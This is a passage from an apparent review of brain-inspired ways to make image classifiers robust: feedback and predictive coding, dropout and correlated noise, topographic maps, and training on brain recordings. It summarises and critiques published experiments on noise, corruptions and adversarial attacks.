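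A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that any such repair took place. Running a layer ten times amounts to passing the image through ten layers with identical weights, and a feedback path also adds weights of its own. A one-way network with the same extra layers or weights might do equally well, so a good control keeps the number of steps and weights the same and removes only the feedback. Standard models may also have something like recurrence already. In *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues (2026) found that the layers of large vision transformers fall into blocks, and they propose that these networks are recurrent in effect.

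### Predictive coding against noise

In 2021, Choksi and colleagues released Predify, a software library that adds predictive-coding loops to an existing network. According to Khan and colleagues, these loops improved results on 16 of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (the standard 15 and four extras), including several kinds of noise. The benefit was broad, but this count doesn't measure how large it was.

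In *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues studied when feedback connections matter, testing a three-layer convolutional network, a ResNet18 and an EfficientNetB0 on corrupted images from 100 categories. The networks relied more on top-down predictions as the noise increased, and in the deeper networks this was clearest in the lower layers. This is consistent with feedback compensating for poor evidence from the image.

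Khan and colleagues applied the idea to grasping objects instead of naming them. They trained convolutional networks on Jacquard, a collection of images of 11,619 objects with about five million marked grasps. Each network took a colour image and a depth image and produced maps of where and at what angle a gripper could take hold. They then froze the network, trained feedback connections to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of later layers, and ran 15 predictive-coding steps on images with added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve.

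The steps reduced the squared error of the maps at every level of noise but slightly increased it on clean images. On average, feedback loops that spanned two blocks of layers helped more than shorter or longer ones. In the larger network, two-block loops worked best near the input, which fits Alamia and colleagues' finding about lower layers.

The gain did not carry over to the usual measure in robotics, which counts an image as a success if at least one proposed grasp overlaps a marked one by a quarter or more and differs from it by at most 30 degrees. Results on this measure showed no clear trend with the length or position of the loop, and Khan and colleagues report that the effect of feedback on it ran contrary to the improvement in the maps. They argue that squared error is a better measure of visual processing before an animal commits to one grasp. But squared error also favours averaged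 maps. They think the corrections may pull activity towards an average prototype, which would explain the loss on clean images. The same pull might reduce squared error on noisy images without producing a better grasp.

The comparison was also between the first step and the fifteenth of the same network, so it can't separate feedback from extra processing.

### Feedback through a whole network

Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, included a control for extra processing. Their networks send the output of the last layers all the way back to the input, where it joins the image for the next pass. To keep the loop stable, each pass changes the network's state less than the one before. In its simplest form the rule is

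h(t + 1) = h(t) + e^(−t) · δ(t)

where h is the state and δ(t) is the output of pass t. Over five passes the multipliers are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, so the first two passes account for 87% of the total weight.

Calhas and Oliveira trained a ResNet-18 with and without feedback on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, adding the same level of Gaussian noise in training and testing. They averaged the results of five runs.

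| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no noise | 41.8% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy at the highest noise | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| Drop in accuracy | 14.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Share of accuracy retained | 66% | 72% |

The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level, which Calhas and Oliveira call stronger robustness. But noise reduced its accuracy more than the one-way network's, shrinking its lead from 5.5 points to 1.8. These figures suggest that feedback improved classification in general but did not make the network more resistant to noise.

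A second experiment, on medical images, included a control for repeated processing. The control network ran for the same number of passes as the full feedback network, with the same weights and amount of computation, but its feedback signal was set to zero after the first pass. The networks were trained on clean retina photographs and then classified copies with eight kinds of corruption. The average area under the ROC curve across the eight corruptions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.683 for a plain ResNet-50, 0.688 for the control and 0.697 for the full network. About a third of the small gain over ResNet-50 therefore came from repeated processing alone.

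Calhas and Oliveira found that, across their datasets, the network with feedback performed significantly better than the version with feedback silenced (p = 0.015). But on the five sets of uncorrupted medical images, feedback scored higher on two, lower on two and the same on one. Feedback also did not help against Gaussian noise, where the full network scored 0.691 and the plain ResNet-50 scored 0.701. These networks were not trained on noise.

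### Feedback with and without dropout

Greco and colleagues report that earlier attempts to separate the effects of lateral and top-down connections gave mixed results. In 2017, Spoerer and colleagues tested both types on hidden objects and noisy images. Neither was consistently better, but the networks had different numbers of weights. In 2019, Kietzmann and colleagues removed each type in turn and found that lateral connections contributed more than top-down ones, both to recognising objects and to matching brain recordings. Most of this early work also trained only one copy of each network.

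Greco and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. All their networks had three convolutional layers with lateral recurrence and ran for ten steps, giving an answer at each step. Half also had feedback from the third layer to the first. The networks without feedback had wider layers to compensate, so both types had nearly the same number of weights (1,570,522 without feedback and 1,590,602 with it). The researchers trained half of each type with dropout, which silenced each unit with a probability of 0.5. They trained ten copies of each of the four versions on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation.

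On clean images all four versions reached about 70% accuracy, with the networks without feedback slightly ahead. Greco and colleagues then added strong Gaussian noise to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. Among networks trained without dropout, those with feedback did worse than those without it as the noise increased. The networks with feedback that were trained with dropout were the most accurate of the four on noisy images and held their accuracy best over the ten steps. In idw's *Brain research* (2026), a press release on the study's publication in *Patterns*, Greco says the team had expected feedback alone to be enough.

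Under adversarial attack, feedback improved accuracy against the stronger perturbations even without dropout, though combining the two again worked best. *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) describes a later test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. With 95% of the pixels corrupted, the networks with feedback and dropout improved from step to step, while those trained without dropout stayed close to chance.

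The matching was imperfect, since the published layer sizes imply that the feedback networks do roughly a fifth more arithmetic per step. But extra arithmetic can't explain why feedback hurt without dropout and helped with it. This interaction between feedback and dropout is the strongest evidence in the study. It might also explain some of the earlier disappointing results, since Greco and colleagues say those experiments didn't use dropout.

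Greco and colleagues also examined the first layer's activity after it combined the two streams. This activity resembled the feedback signal more than the image signal, and dropout strengthened the resemblance. Combining the streams consistently reduced the number of independent directions in which the activity varied only when the network had both feedback and dropout. The researchers conclude that feedback restricts the activity to a compact set of patterns. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't show that the compactness causes the robustness.

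Several features of the tests favour caution:

- The noise was different at each of the ten steps, so the networks could average it out. The average of ten independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.8 has a standard deviation of only about 0.25. A single noisy photograph offers no such help.
- The attack took one step, using the gradient of a separate two-layer network. Even the networks with neither feedback nor dropout still classified roughly a third of the images correctly at a limit of 0.05. Direct attacks with a smaller limit left some of Su and Kempe's networks with less than 1%.
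- The networks were small, and robustness had a price. When each network stopped as soon as it was confident enough, those with feedback and dropout needed about half as many steps as the plain ones but lost about 10% in accuracy. Maier notes that the cost on clean images grows on CIFAR-100.

The experiment also did not include a feedforward network trained on noisy images, so it doesn't test premise 4, that simpler methods do not give the same gain.

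### Is dropout a model of neural noise?

Greco and colleagues use dropout to simulate the variability of real neurons, with some support from work they cite. Aitken and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout, but not with other types of noise, reproduced how individual cells in mouse visual cortex gradually change what they respond to.

Two controls in the *Patterns* version, which Maier describes, weaken the comparison. Real neurons are variable both when an animal is learning and when it is looking at something. When the researchers left dropout on during testing, every network became less accurate, and those trained without dropout fell to chance. When they replaced dropout with Gaussian noise added to the units' activity, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage.

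Dropout therefore seems to serve mainly as a training aid here, as it does in standard models. The feedback, rather than the dropout, makes these networks brain-inspired. Noise that grows with a unit's activity, like VOneNet's, might still combine well with feedback.

### Noise with a structure

When one neuron in the cortex fires more than usual, certain others tend to do so too. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this kind of correlated noise protects a network better than independent noise.

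They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing, and recorded the activity x of its second layer for each clean picture and x′ for an altered copy. They then added random noise to that layer, drawn from a bell curve with covariance

C = a · Cov(x′ − x)

where a sets the overall strength. If blurring a picture tends to raise two units together, the noise also tends to raise them together. Preble and colleagues froze the network up to the noisy layer and retrained the rest on clean pictures. The later layers could then learn to ignore the kinds of change that blurring produces, without training on a blurred picture.

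For comparison, they used two kinds of independent noise, one whose size varied from unit to unit and one of equal size everywhere. All the noise types had the same total variance. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. AutoPGD (AutoAttack's version of PGD) and Square Attack both had a limit of 0.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the picture | Correlated noise | Independent, size varies | Independent, equal size | No noise |
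|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Elastic stretching | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Correlated noise more than doubled accuracy under motion blur, while independent noise had no effect. The gradient-based AutoPGD attack was much more effective than the gradient-free Square Attack, so the results lack one common sign of masked gradients. An attack that averages gradients would be a stronger test.

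The main weakness is that the noise in the table was derived from the same type and strength of alteration used in the test. Noise derived from one everyday alteration gave little or no protection against most others, except between related pairs such as brightness and snow. Protection against adversarial attacks transferred better, since noise derived from one attack also worked against others. Noise derived from images with Gaussian speckle even protected slightly better against strong AutoPGD attacks than noise derived from AutoPGD itself.

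Stronger internal noise also reduced accuracy on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training worked better, scoring 74% against PGD with a limit of 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept, and point out that a brain would have to find the right correlations without matched pairs of clean and altered images. For an engineer who has those pairs, the obvious alternative is to train on the altered images directly.

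### Large images and strong attacks

None of these experiments shows a feedback network withstanding strong attacks on full-size ImageNet photographs. The evidence closest to that scale, including the Predify result, comes from tests on corrupted images. *The attentive reconstruction of objects* reports that a network whose feedback reconstructs the object did better than a standard convolutional network on images from ImageNet-C and matched people's reaction times and errors more closely. Calhas and Oliveira used ImageNet, but at 64 by 64 pixels and without adversarial attacks. Preble and colleagues used strong attacks, but on clothing pictures and, with a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. Internal noise has been tested at a larger scale in VOneNet, which failed against the stronger attacks on ImageNet.

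Attacking a feedback network properly takes care, because the gradient can fade as it passes back through many steps. Greco and colleagues' networks should be among the easier to test, since they run for only ten steps and their outputs are repeatable with dropout switched off after training. Maier reports that the code and trained weights are public, so anyone could run AutoAttack on these networks.

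## Networks whose units are arranged in brain-like maps

Topographic networks copy the arrangement of the cortex, where neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. Their designers place the units on an imaginary sheet and penalise differences between neighbours during training. In one small study, a penalty of this kind helped networks withstand noise in their weights, but gave them little or no advantage over ordinary networks on noisy images. Larger topographic networks still perform well after many of their weights are removed. There appear to be no published results for any topographic network on the full ImageNet-C benchmark, under strong adversarial attacks or with partly hidden objects.

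### Maps in the cortex

The edge angle that neurons prefer changes gradually across the surface of V1, except at points called pinwheels, where neurons preferring every angle meet. *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes similar maps for stripe width and colour. Further along the ventral stream, neurons that respond most strongly to faces, places, limbs or written words cluster in patches.

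Neuroscientists disagree about what the maps are for. A common theory is that they save energy by shortening the connections between neurons that work together. In *Cortical Maps*, Swindale and Goodhill (2022) ask whether the maps have any real function. This uncertainty weakens premise 2, that an identifiable feature of the visual system makes it robust. If maps only save wiring, a simulated network, which has no wires to shorten, may gain nothing from them.

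"Topographic" refers to how a network's units are arranged. It is easy to confuse with "topological", as in topological data analysis, which describes shapes by properties that survive stretching, such as the number of holes. For example, a handwritten 8 has two holes and a 0 has one, even if the writing is poor. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) reports that adding information about the digits' holes and overall shape to a simple classifier made it more accurate on corrupted MNIST digits.

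### How training produces a map

Most topographic networks learn by reducing the sum of two losses:

L = L_task + λ · L_spatial

The task loss measures errors in classification, the spatial loss measures how much neighbouring units differ, and λ sets the strength of the map. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, compared two spatial losses:

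weight similarity = average of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over neighbouring units i and j

activation similarity = average of (1 − rᵢⱼ) over neighbouring units i and j

Here wᵢ is the list of weights on the connections into unit i, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of units i and j to a batch of images.

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced a third, called TopoLoss:

TopoLoss = −(1/N) Σ (Cₖ · C′ₖ) / (‖Cₖ‖ ‖C′ₖ‖)

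Cₖ is a map of the weights from input k to the unit at each position on the sheet, and N is the number of maps. C′ₖ is a blurred copy of Cₖ, made by shrinking the map to a third of its height and width and enlarging it back to its original size. Blurring barely changes a smooth map, so the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to its minimum of −1.

A small example is a sheet with a single row of four units, each with two incoming weights. Two units have weights (1, 0) and respond to vertical edges (V), and two have weights (0, 1) and respond to horizontal edges (H). The batch contains two pictures of vertical edges and two of horizontal edges, so the responses of two units have a correlation of 1 if the units are the same kind and −1 if they are not. For simplicity, the blur averages the first two positions together and the last two together.

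| Order of units | Weight similarity loss | Activation similarity loss | TopoLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V H V H | 1.41 | 2.00 | −0.71 |
| V V H H | 0.47 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

All three losses are lower for the second order. During training, however, the units stay in place, and backpropagation changes their weights until neighbours are more alike. If this went so far that all four units had weights (0.5, 0.5), the weight similarity loss would be zero, but the layer could no longer tell vertical edges from horizontal ones. The task loss works against that outcome, and a high λ usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

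### Maps made after training

Researchers can also make a map from a network that has already been trained. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) used a self-organising map, a procedure that places similar features close together on a sheet. As Deb and colleagues point out, this leaves the network's representations unchanged. The network produces the same output for each image, including altered ones, as it did before the map was made, so the map cannot make it more robust.

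A spatial loss applied during training could help in at least two ways. It could make the units partly redundant, so that one can compensate for damage to another. It could also confine the network's activity to fewer independent directions, which researchers measure as effective dimensionality:

D = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the variance of the activity along direction i. Four directions with equal variance give a D of 4, while variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10, or 1.6. Truong and Hasson cite earlier work in which representations with fewer dimensions were more resilient to several kinds of disturbance.

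Redundancy should help more with damaged weights than with damaged images. Suppose nine units do the same job. If independent noise disturbs the weight on each unit's output, averaging the nine signals cuts the typical error to a third. But noise in the image shifts all nine outputs in the same way, so averaging doesn't help.

### Noisy weights and noisy images

Truong and Hasson trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In each network, a layer of 121 units just before the output formed an 11-by-11 sheet, and the spatial loss applied only to that layer. They trained ten networks with each of the two losses at each of six strengths, with λ from 0.1 to 3, and ten control networks with the same layers but no spatial loss.

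The controls reached about 97% accuracy on clean MNIST digits and 78% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Stronger maps lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on MNIST, although the weakest weight similarity setting slightly improved it. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for activation similarity scored 77 to 78%, and those trained for weight similarity scored 74 to 77%.

Truong and Hasson tested how well the networks tolerate damage by adding random noise to the weights between the sheet and the ten output units. They used four noise strengths and repeated each test 100 times. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 5 to 10% in the weight similarity networks and by 10 to 20% in the activation similarity networks. On CIFAR-10, the average fall was twice as large in the activation similarity networks as in the weight similarity networks. The weight similarity networks also did better than the controls on both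 datasets.

They also treated each output unit's 121 weights as a prototype of its category and measured how similar the ten prototypes were to one another. Noise changed these similarities least in the weight similarity networks and most in the controls. They added noise only to the last set of connections, so these tests don't show how damage to earlier layers would affect the networks. If the spatial loss also makes the final weights larger, noise of a given size would do proportionally less harm. Scaling the noise to each network's weights would check for this.

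The tests with noisy images used white noise, salt-and-pepper noise and pink noise, which varies more over large areas than over small ones. They used each type at five strengths, and none appeared in training. On MNIST, weight similarity was generally better than activation similarity. On CIFAR-10, it was better only at higher noise levels and otherwise about the same.

Weight similarity matched or beat the ordinary controls only at the strongest setting, where λ was 3. Even this result may be too favourable, because each score is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under noise. A topographic network with 74% clean accuracy would have to keep 52.7% of it to be as accurate as a control that keeps half of its 78%. Truong and Hasson conclude that weight similarity makes networks more robust to both kinds of noise, but the evidence is much stronger for noise in the weights.

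Activation similarity did worse partly because it failed to produce a smooth map. Many units became near-copies of one neighbour but differed from others, which left stripes across the sheet. With λ at 3 on MNIST, about 21% of unit pairs had almost perfectly correlated responses under activation similarity, compared with 12% under weight similarity. Having more near-copies evidently wasn't enough to make a network more robust. Weight similarity reduced effective dimensionality faster, which fits the explanation that robustness comes from having fewer dimensions.

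The failure also depends on the form of the loss. In 2023, Poli and colleagues used a global version that sets a target similarity for every pair of units:

target = 1 / (d + 1)

where d is the distance between them on the sheet. The target is 0.5 for units one step apart and 0.1 for units nine steps apart. Because this loss penalises distant units for being too similar, it discourages scattered copies. When Truong and Hasson tried it, they obtained very different maps from those of the local activation loss.

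It remains unclear whether the networks need a map. In *Beyond topography*, the journal version of the study, Truong and Hasson call the method "topographic regularization", where regularisation means any penalty that limits what a network can learn. They also cite networks without maps that became more robust when training made their parts more similar. A good control would give each unit eight randomly chosen partners instead of its eight neighbours. If that network withstood noise equally well, the benefit would come from similarity between units rather than their arrangement on a sheet.

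### Larger networks and pruning

Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to much larger networks, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the map. A ResNet-18 with maps in the same eight places as TDANN, an earlier topographic network, lost 3% in accuracy, compared with 6% for TDANN. At the strongest setting, the loss was 25%. A ResNet-50 with a weak map scored about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18, a considerably smaller network.

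In Deb and colleagues' networks, smoother maps were significantly correlated with lower effective dimensionality. Dimensionality was not significantly correlated with accuracy, although earlier researchers had suspected that topographic networks had fewer dimensions simply because they were worse at the task.

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) reports a similar fall in dimensionality in a small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet categories with a penalty on squared differences between neighbours' weights. At the stronger of the two main settings, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. The study's main question was instead whether maps make a network easier to interpret.

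TopoNets also tolerated pruning better than ordinary networks. As Deb and colleagues set a growing share of the smallest weights to zero, accuracy fell more slowly in the topographic ResNets than in the ordinary ones. Tolerance to pruning is useful for making networks smaller, but it doesn't show that they stay accurate on altered images. For example, suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 0.01, and both inputs are 1. Pruning the smaller weight lowers the total from 3.01 to 3, while noise that raises the first input to 1.5 raises the total from 3.01 to 4.51. Pruning has little effect because the total depends almost entirely on the larger weight, which also makes the unit sensitive to noise in that weight's input.

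### Removing part of the sheet

Most topographic networks still use convolution, which applies identical filters everywhere in the image. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, removed this restriction in their All-TNN. Each unit sees a small part of the image and learns its own weights, while a spatial loss encourages similar weights in neighbouring units:

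L_spatial = Σ over layers of the average cosine distance between neighbours' weights

The cosine distance is 0 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. The strength of the loss, α, has the same role as λ.

Lu and colleagues trained five copies of each network on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. A convolutional network reached 43.2% accuracy. A network with neither shared filters nor a map reached 36.9%, and All-TNNs, which add the map, scored between 34.5% and 36.0%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from removing shared filters.

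The spatial loss produced large areas of similar units, mostly towards the edges of the sheet, and more varied units near the centre, where objects usually appear. Lu and colleagues then removed a quarter of the units from either the more uniform areas or the more varied ones.

| Network | Intact | Uniform areas removed | Varied areas removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared filters, no map | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
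| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that smoothness in an All-TNN shows which units are relatively safe to remove. But the same figures show that a map can make a network more vulnerable to losing units. At α = 10, removing the varied areas lowered performance by 25.7 points, while the network without a map lost 11.3 points in the worse of the two removals. Strengthening the map from α = 1 to α = 100 also made removing the uniform areas more harmful.

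This is compatible with Truong and Hasson's results, because they spread noise across all the connections leaving the sheet. A unit's neighbours can compensate for scattered damage, but not if the whole neighbourhood is lost. A topographic network might therefore tolerate random faults in its weights but be vulnerable to the loss of one region.

Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit in energy use. They estimated how much energy each network would use if it were made of biological neurons, and the convolutional network's total was about 16 times that of an All-TNN with α set to 10. Most of this difference comes from giving up shared filters, but arranging the units in a map cut energy use by a further 36%. This fits the theory that cortical maps save energy.

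### Matching brains and behaviour

All-TNNs also resemble people in how well they recognise objects in different places. Lu and colleagues showed 30 people pictures of objects for 40 ms at one of 25 positions. People's pattern of accuracy across positions correlated at 0.31 with that of an All-TNN (α = 10) and at 0.10 with that of a convolutional network. The highest correlation possible with the human data was about 0.87. But people recognise objects better in their usual places, and a network with the same bias will do worse when an object appears somewhere unexpected.

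Margalit and colleagues built TDANN to explain why the brain has maps. They gave each convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 a sheet whose size matched estimates of human cortical area. They trained the network with SimCLR, which learns from photographs without category labels, and added a spatial loss with a weight of 0.25, which made nearby units respond more similarly than distant ones. A simple classifier trained on the network's output reached 43.9% accuracy, compared with 48.5% without the spatial loss.

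Tests compared TDANN's maps with those in the brain. TDANN scored 0.64 to 0.83 across training runs for how smoothly preferred angles changed across its map, and macaque V1 scored 0.68. TDANN had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels in a standard area, fewer than the 3.1 expected in macaques. Its later layers developed patches for particular categories, as the human brain does.

TDANN doesn't match every part of visual cortex. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* found that it reproduced the map on the underside of the brain that separates animate from inanimate things, but not a map on the side of the brain that depends on the actions associated with objects. These comparisons test TDANN as a model of cortex, so a good match wouldn't establish that the network handles blur or noise well.

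### Few robustness tests in 2026

Work on topographic networks in 2026 has mostly pursued other questions. Sander and Hasson (2026), in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, found that on CIFAR-10, training with category labels and contrastive training produced different maps but similar accuracy. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network with one continuous sheet for vision, hearing and language, intended to help find specialised regions in the brain. Deb and colleagues released TopoLoss as a software package that takes two lines of code to add, so an ImageNet-C test of a large topographic network should be easy to run.

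The closest thing to such a test is *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, November 2026), which replaces the spatial loss with a fixed rule. The rule is adapted from the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. For each unit, the network averages the eight surrounding values in the layer's input, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average near 5/8 turns on a unit that was off, and an average near 3/8 keeps a unit on if it was already on, with gradual transitions between these cases. Training cannot change the rule, but the other weights adapt to it, and the activity maps become smooth.

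Cohen and Gilmore tested several kinds of network on small images with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the three noise types in ImageNet-C. Networks with the rule were substantially more accurate on noisy images than otherwise identical networks, though they lost some accuracy on clean ones. In one comparison, Cohen and Gilmore trained small networks with and without the rule to the same clean accuracy, which makes the results easier to interpret.

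The rule is named after lateral inhibition, the way neighbouring neurons suppress one another, but its details come from a mathematical game, so it is only loosely brain-inspired. Some of the gain may also come from simple averaging. In the fully connected and small convolutional networks, the first layer's rule takes the image's pixels as input, and averaging eight pixels reduces independent noise to about 35% of its original size. Blurring the image slightly would have a similar effect. Averaging helps most when noise disturbs each pixel separately, as all three noise types do. Fog and blur affect neighbouring pixels together, so the rule might help much less against them.

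## Training on brain recordings, and whether similarity to the brain causes robustness

Researchers can train a network on brain recordings without deciding in advance which feature of the brain to copy, as they must when designing front ends, feedback loops or maps. They record from the visual system while an animal or a person looks at pictures, then train the network to both classify images and reproduce the recordings. Networks trained this way are usually somewhat more robust than ordinary ones, and shuffling the recordings removes part or all of the benefit. But in the mouse experiments, similarities between images calculated from their pixels work about as well as those calculated from the mice's recordings. Among existing networks, those that score higher for similarity to the brain are only slightly harder to attack.

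### Fitting a network to recordings

As in topographic networks, researchers add a second term to the classification loss:

L = L_task + α · L_brain

Here L_brain penalises differences from the recordings, and α sets its strength. The simplest form of L_brain compares responses directly. An extra layer predicts each neuron's response from the activity of one of the network's layers, and the loss is the average squared error:

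L_brain = average of (r̂ₙ(x) − rₙ(x))²

where rₙ(x) is the response of neuron n to image x and r̂ₙ(x) is the prediction.

Another form compares pairs of images. If two pictures produce similar patterns of activity in the animal, they should also do so in the network. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, use

L_brain = [arctanh S_net(i, j) − arctanh S_brain(i, j)]²

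S is the cosine similarity between the patterns for images i and j after subtracting the average pattern, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The arctanh function stretches both ends of that range. Suppose the patterns for images of a fox and a dog have a similarity of 0.6 in the recorded animal's brain and 0.2 in the network. The arctanh values are 0.69 and 0.20, so the loss for that pair is (0.69 − 0.20)², or 0.24. If training raises the network's similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

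Li and colleagues consider matching similarities a stricter method than predicting responses. When a network only has to predict responses, the extra layer can rescale and recombine its features, so the network may predict every neuron well even if its features arrange the images quite differently from the brain.

Researchers usually train a separate network to predict the neurons' responses, and use its output as the target instead of the raw recordings. They do this because a neuron's response varies from one viewing to the next, and no animal can look at every training image. When Li and colleagues used similarities from the raw data, they did not get the same gain in robustness. Because the usual target is a network's approximation of the brain's responses, some of the benefit could come from the predictor network.

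### Recordings from mice and monkeys

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grey ImageNet photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. They then trained a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 pictures, using similarities from the recordings, averaged over eight sessions. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, this network was about 50% accurate, while an ordinary network was about 20% accurate.

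Li and colleagues also tried replacing the mouse data with a random similarity matrix, and with one from VGG-19, an ordinary convolutional network, using a layer that earlier work had found to resemble V1. Both substitutes made the network more robust to noise, but less than the mouse data did. To test robustness to adversarial attacks, they found the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer to each of 1,000 images. The table gives the median, and larger values mean greater robustness.

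| Target similarities | Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Random similarities produced at least half of the gain on both measures, which means much of the improvement did not depend on what the mice saw. An adversarially trained network withstood ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.029, more than eight times the size that made the mouse-trained network fail.

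Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network on neural responses instead of similarities. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs, each for 120 ms. They then trained a VGG-19 to classify greyscale Tiny ImageNet images and to predict the V1 responses from one of its early layers. Averaged over five training runs, it did better than an ordinary VGG-19 on 9 of 14 common corruptions. It improved on noise, blur and digital corruptions but not on weather corruptions, where VOneNet and EVNet also did badly on ImageNet-C. Shuffling the responses among the images removed the benefit entirely.

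Safarani and colleagues also tested whether robustness can pass from one system to another in this way. They trained the early layers of a network on the corruptions themselves, then used its responses to clean pictures as artificial recordings. A second network trained on those responses was nearly as robust as the first in most cases, although its training included no corrupted pictures. This supports premise 3, that a network given the right feature inherits the robustness, at least when the source is another network.

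In 2023, Dapello, Kar and colleagues applied the method to IT, at the far end of the ventral stream. They recorded from six macaques, trained the late layers of a network to match the recordings, and checked the match on animals left out of training. The more IT-like networks made more human-like errors and were harder to attack. But the gains did not extend to kinds of objects that were missing from the recordings, which would be a serious limit for a general-purpose network.

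### Recordings from people

Shao, Ma and colleagues at the University of Illinois compared successive stages of the human visual system in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). They used functional MRI recordings from people who viewed thousands of photographs. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They trained seven predictors, one each for V1, V2, V4 and four higher regions that respond to objects, scenes or shapes. Each predictor then guided a separate ResNet-18 as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

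Networks guided by regions further along the stream gained more robustness to PGD attacks. Those guided by V1 and V2 gained least, the V4 network gained more, and the network guided by TO, a high-level region towards the side of the brain, gained most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller, and when Shao and colleagues reused the networks' features to write captions.

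Shao and colleagues used good controls. One network was guided by an untrained predictor with random weights. Two others were guided by the V1 or TO predictor's responses to a different picture from the one the network was classifying. All three were about as easy to attack as a network with no guide, so neither the extra loss nor brain-like noise explains the gain. The team also trained five networks with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes a network's output change more smoothly as the image changes. These networks became comparably smooth but showed less shape bias than those guided by the higher regions.

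However, none of the baselines used a trained artificial network as its guide. Later layers of an ordinary network also represent objects more abstractly than earlier ones, so using those layers as targets might produce the same order. The main results also give the share of clean accuracy that each network retained, which can favour networks with lower clean accuracy.

In a dissertation on this work, *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness*, Shao (2025) concludes that robustness comes from how the signal changes from region to region, not from any single region. This partly supports premise 2, that an identifiable feature of the visual system is responsible for its robustness. But Shao identifies the feature only loosely, without explaining what the successive regions do to the signal.

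### Replacing the mouse with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, compared the similarities that Li and colleagues had obtained from mice with the cosine similarity of the images' pixels after subtracting the average. They found a correlation of 0.83, so pictures that evoke similar responses in mouse V1 mostly have light and dark areas in the same places.

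They then trained ResNet-18s with pixel similarities as the target. This improved robustness to Gaussian noise and to one type of attack, but not to adversarial images made with another network. A cruder target worked better:

target = 1 if the pixel similarity is above 0.8
target = −1 if it is below −0.8
target = 0 otherwise

In practice they used values just inside 1 and −1, because arctanh is infinite at both. With this target, the network learns to treat near-copies as the same image and to represent almost all other images with unrelated patterns. Attias and colleagues suggest that it learns to treat very similar images as small perturbations of one another.

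Averaged over seven training runs, these networks performed about as well as the mouse-trained ones against Gaussian noise and Boundary Attack, which searches for a small perturbation using only the network's predicted labels. Neither type of network resisted SimBA, which changes one component of the image at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. These shared strengths and weaknesses suggest that the two training targets work in much the same way.

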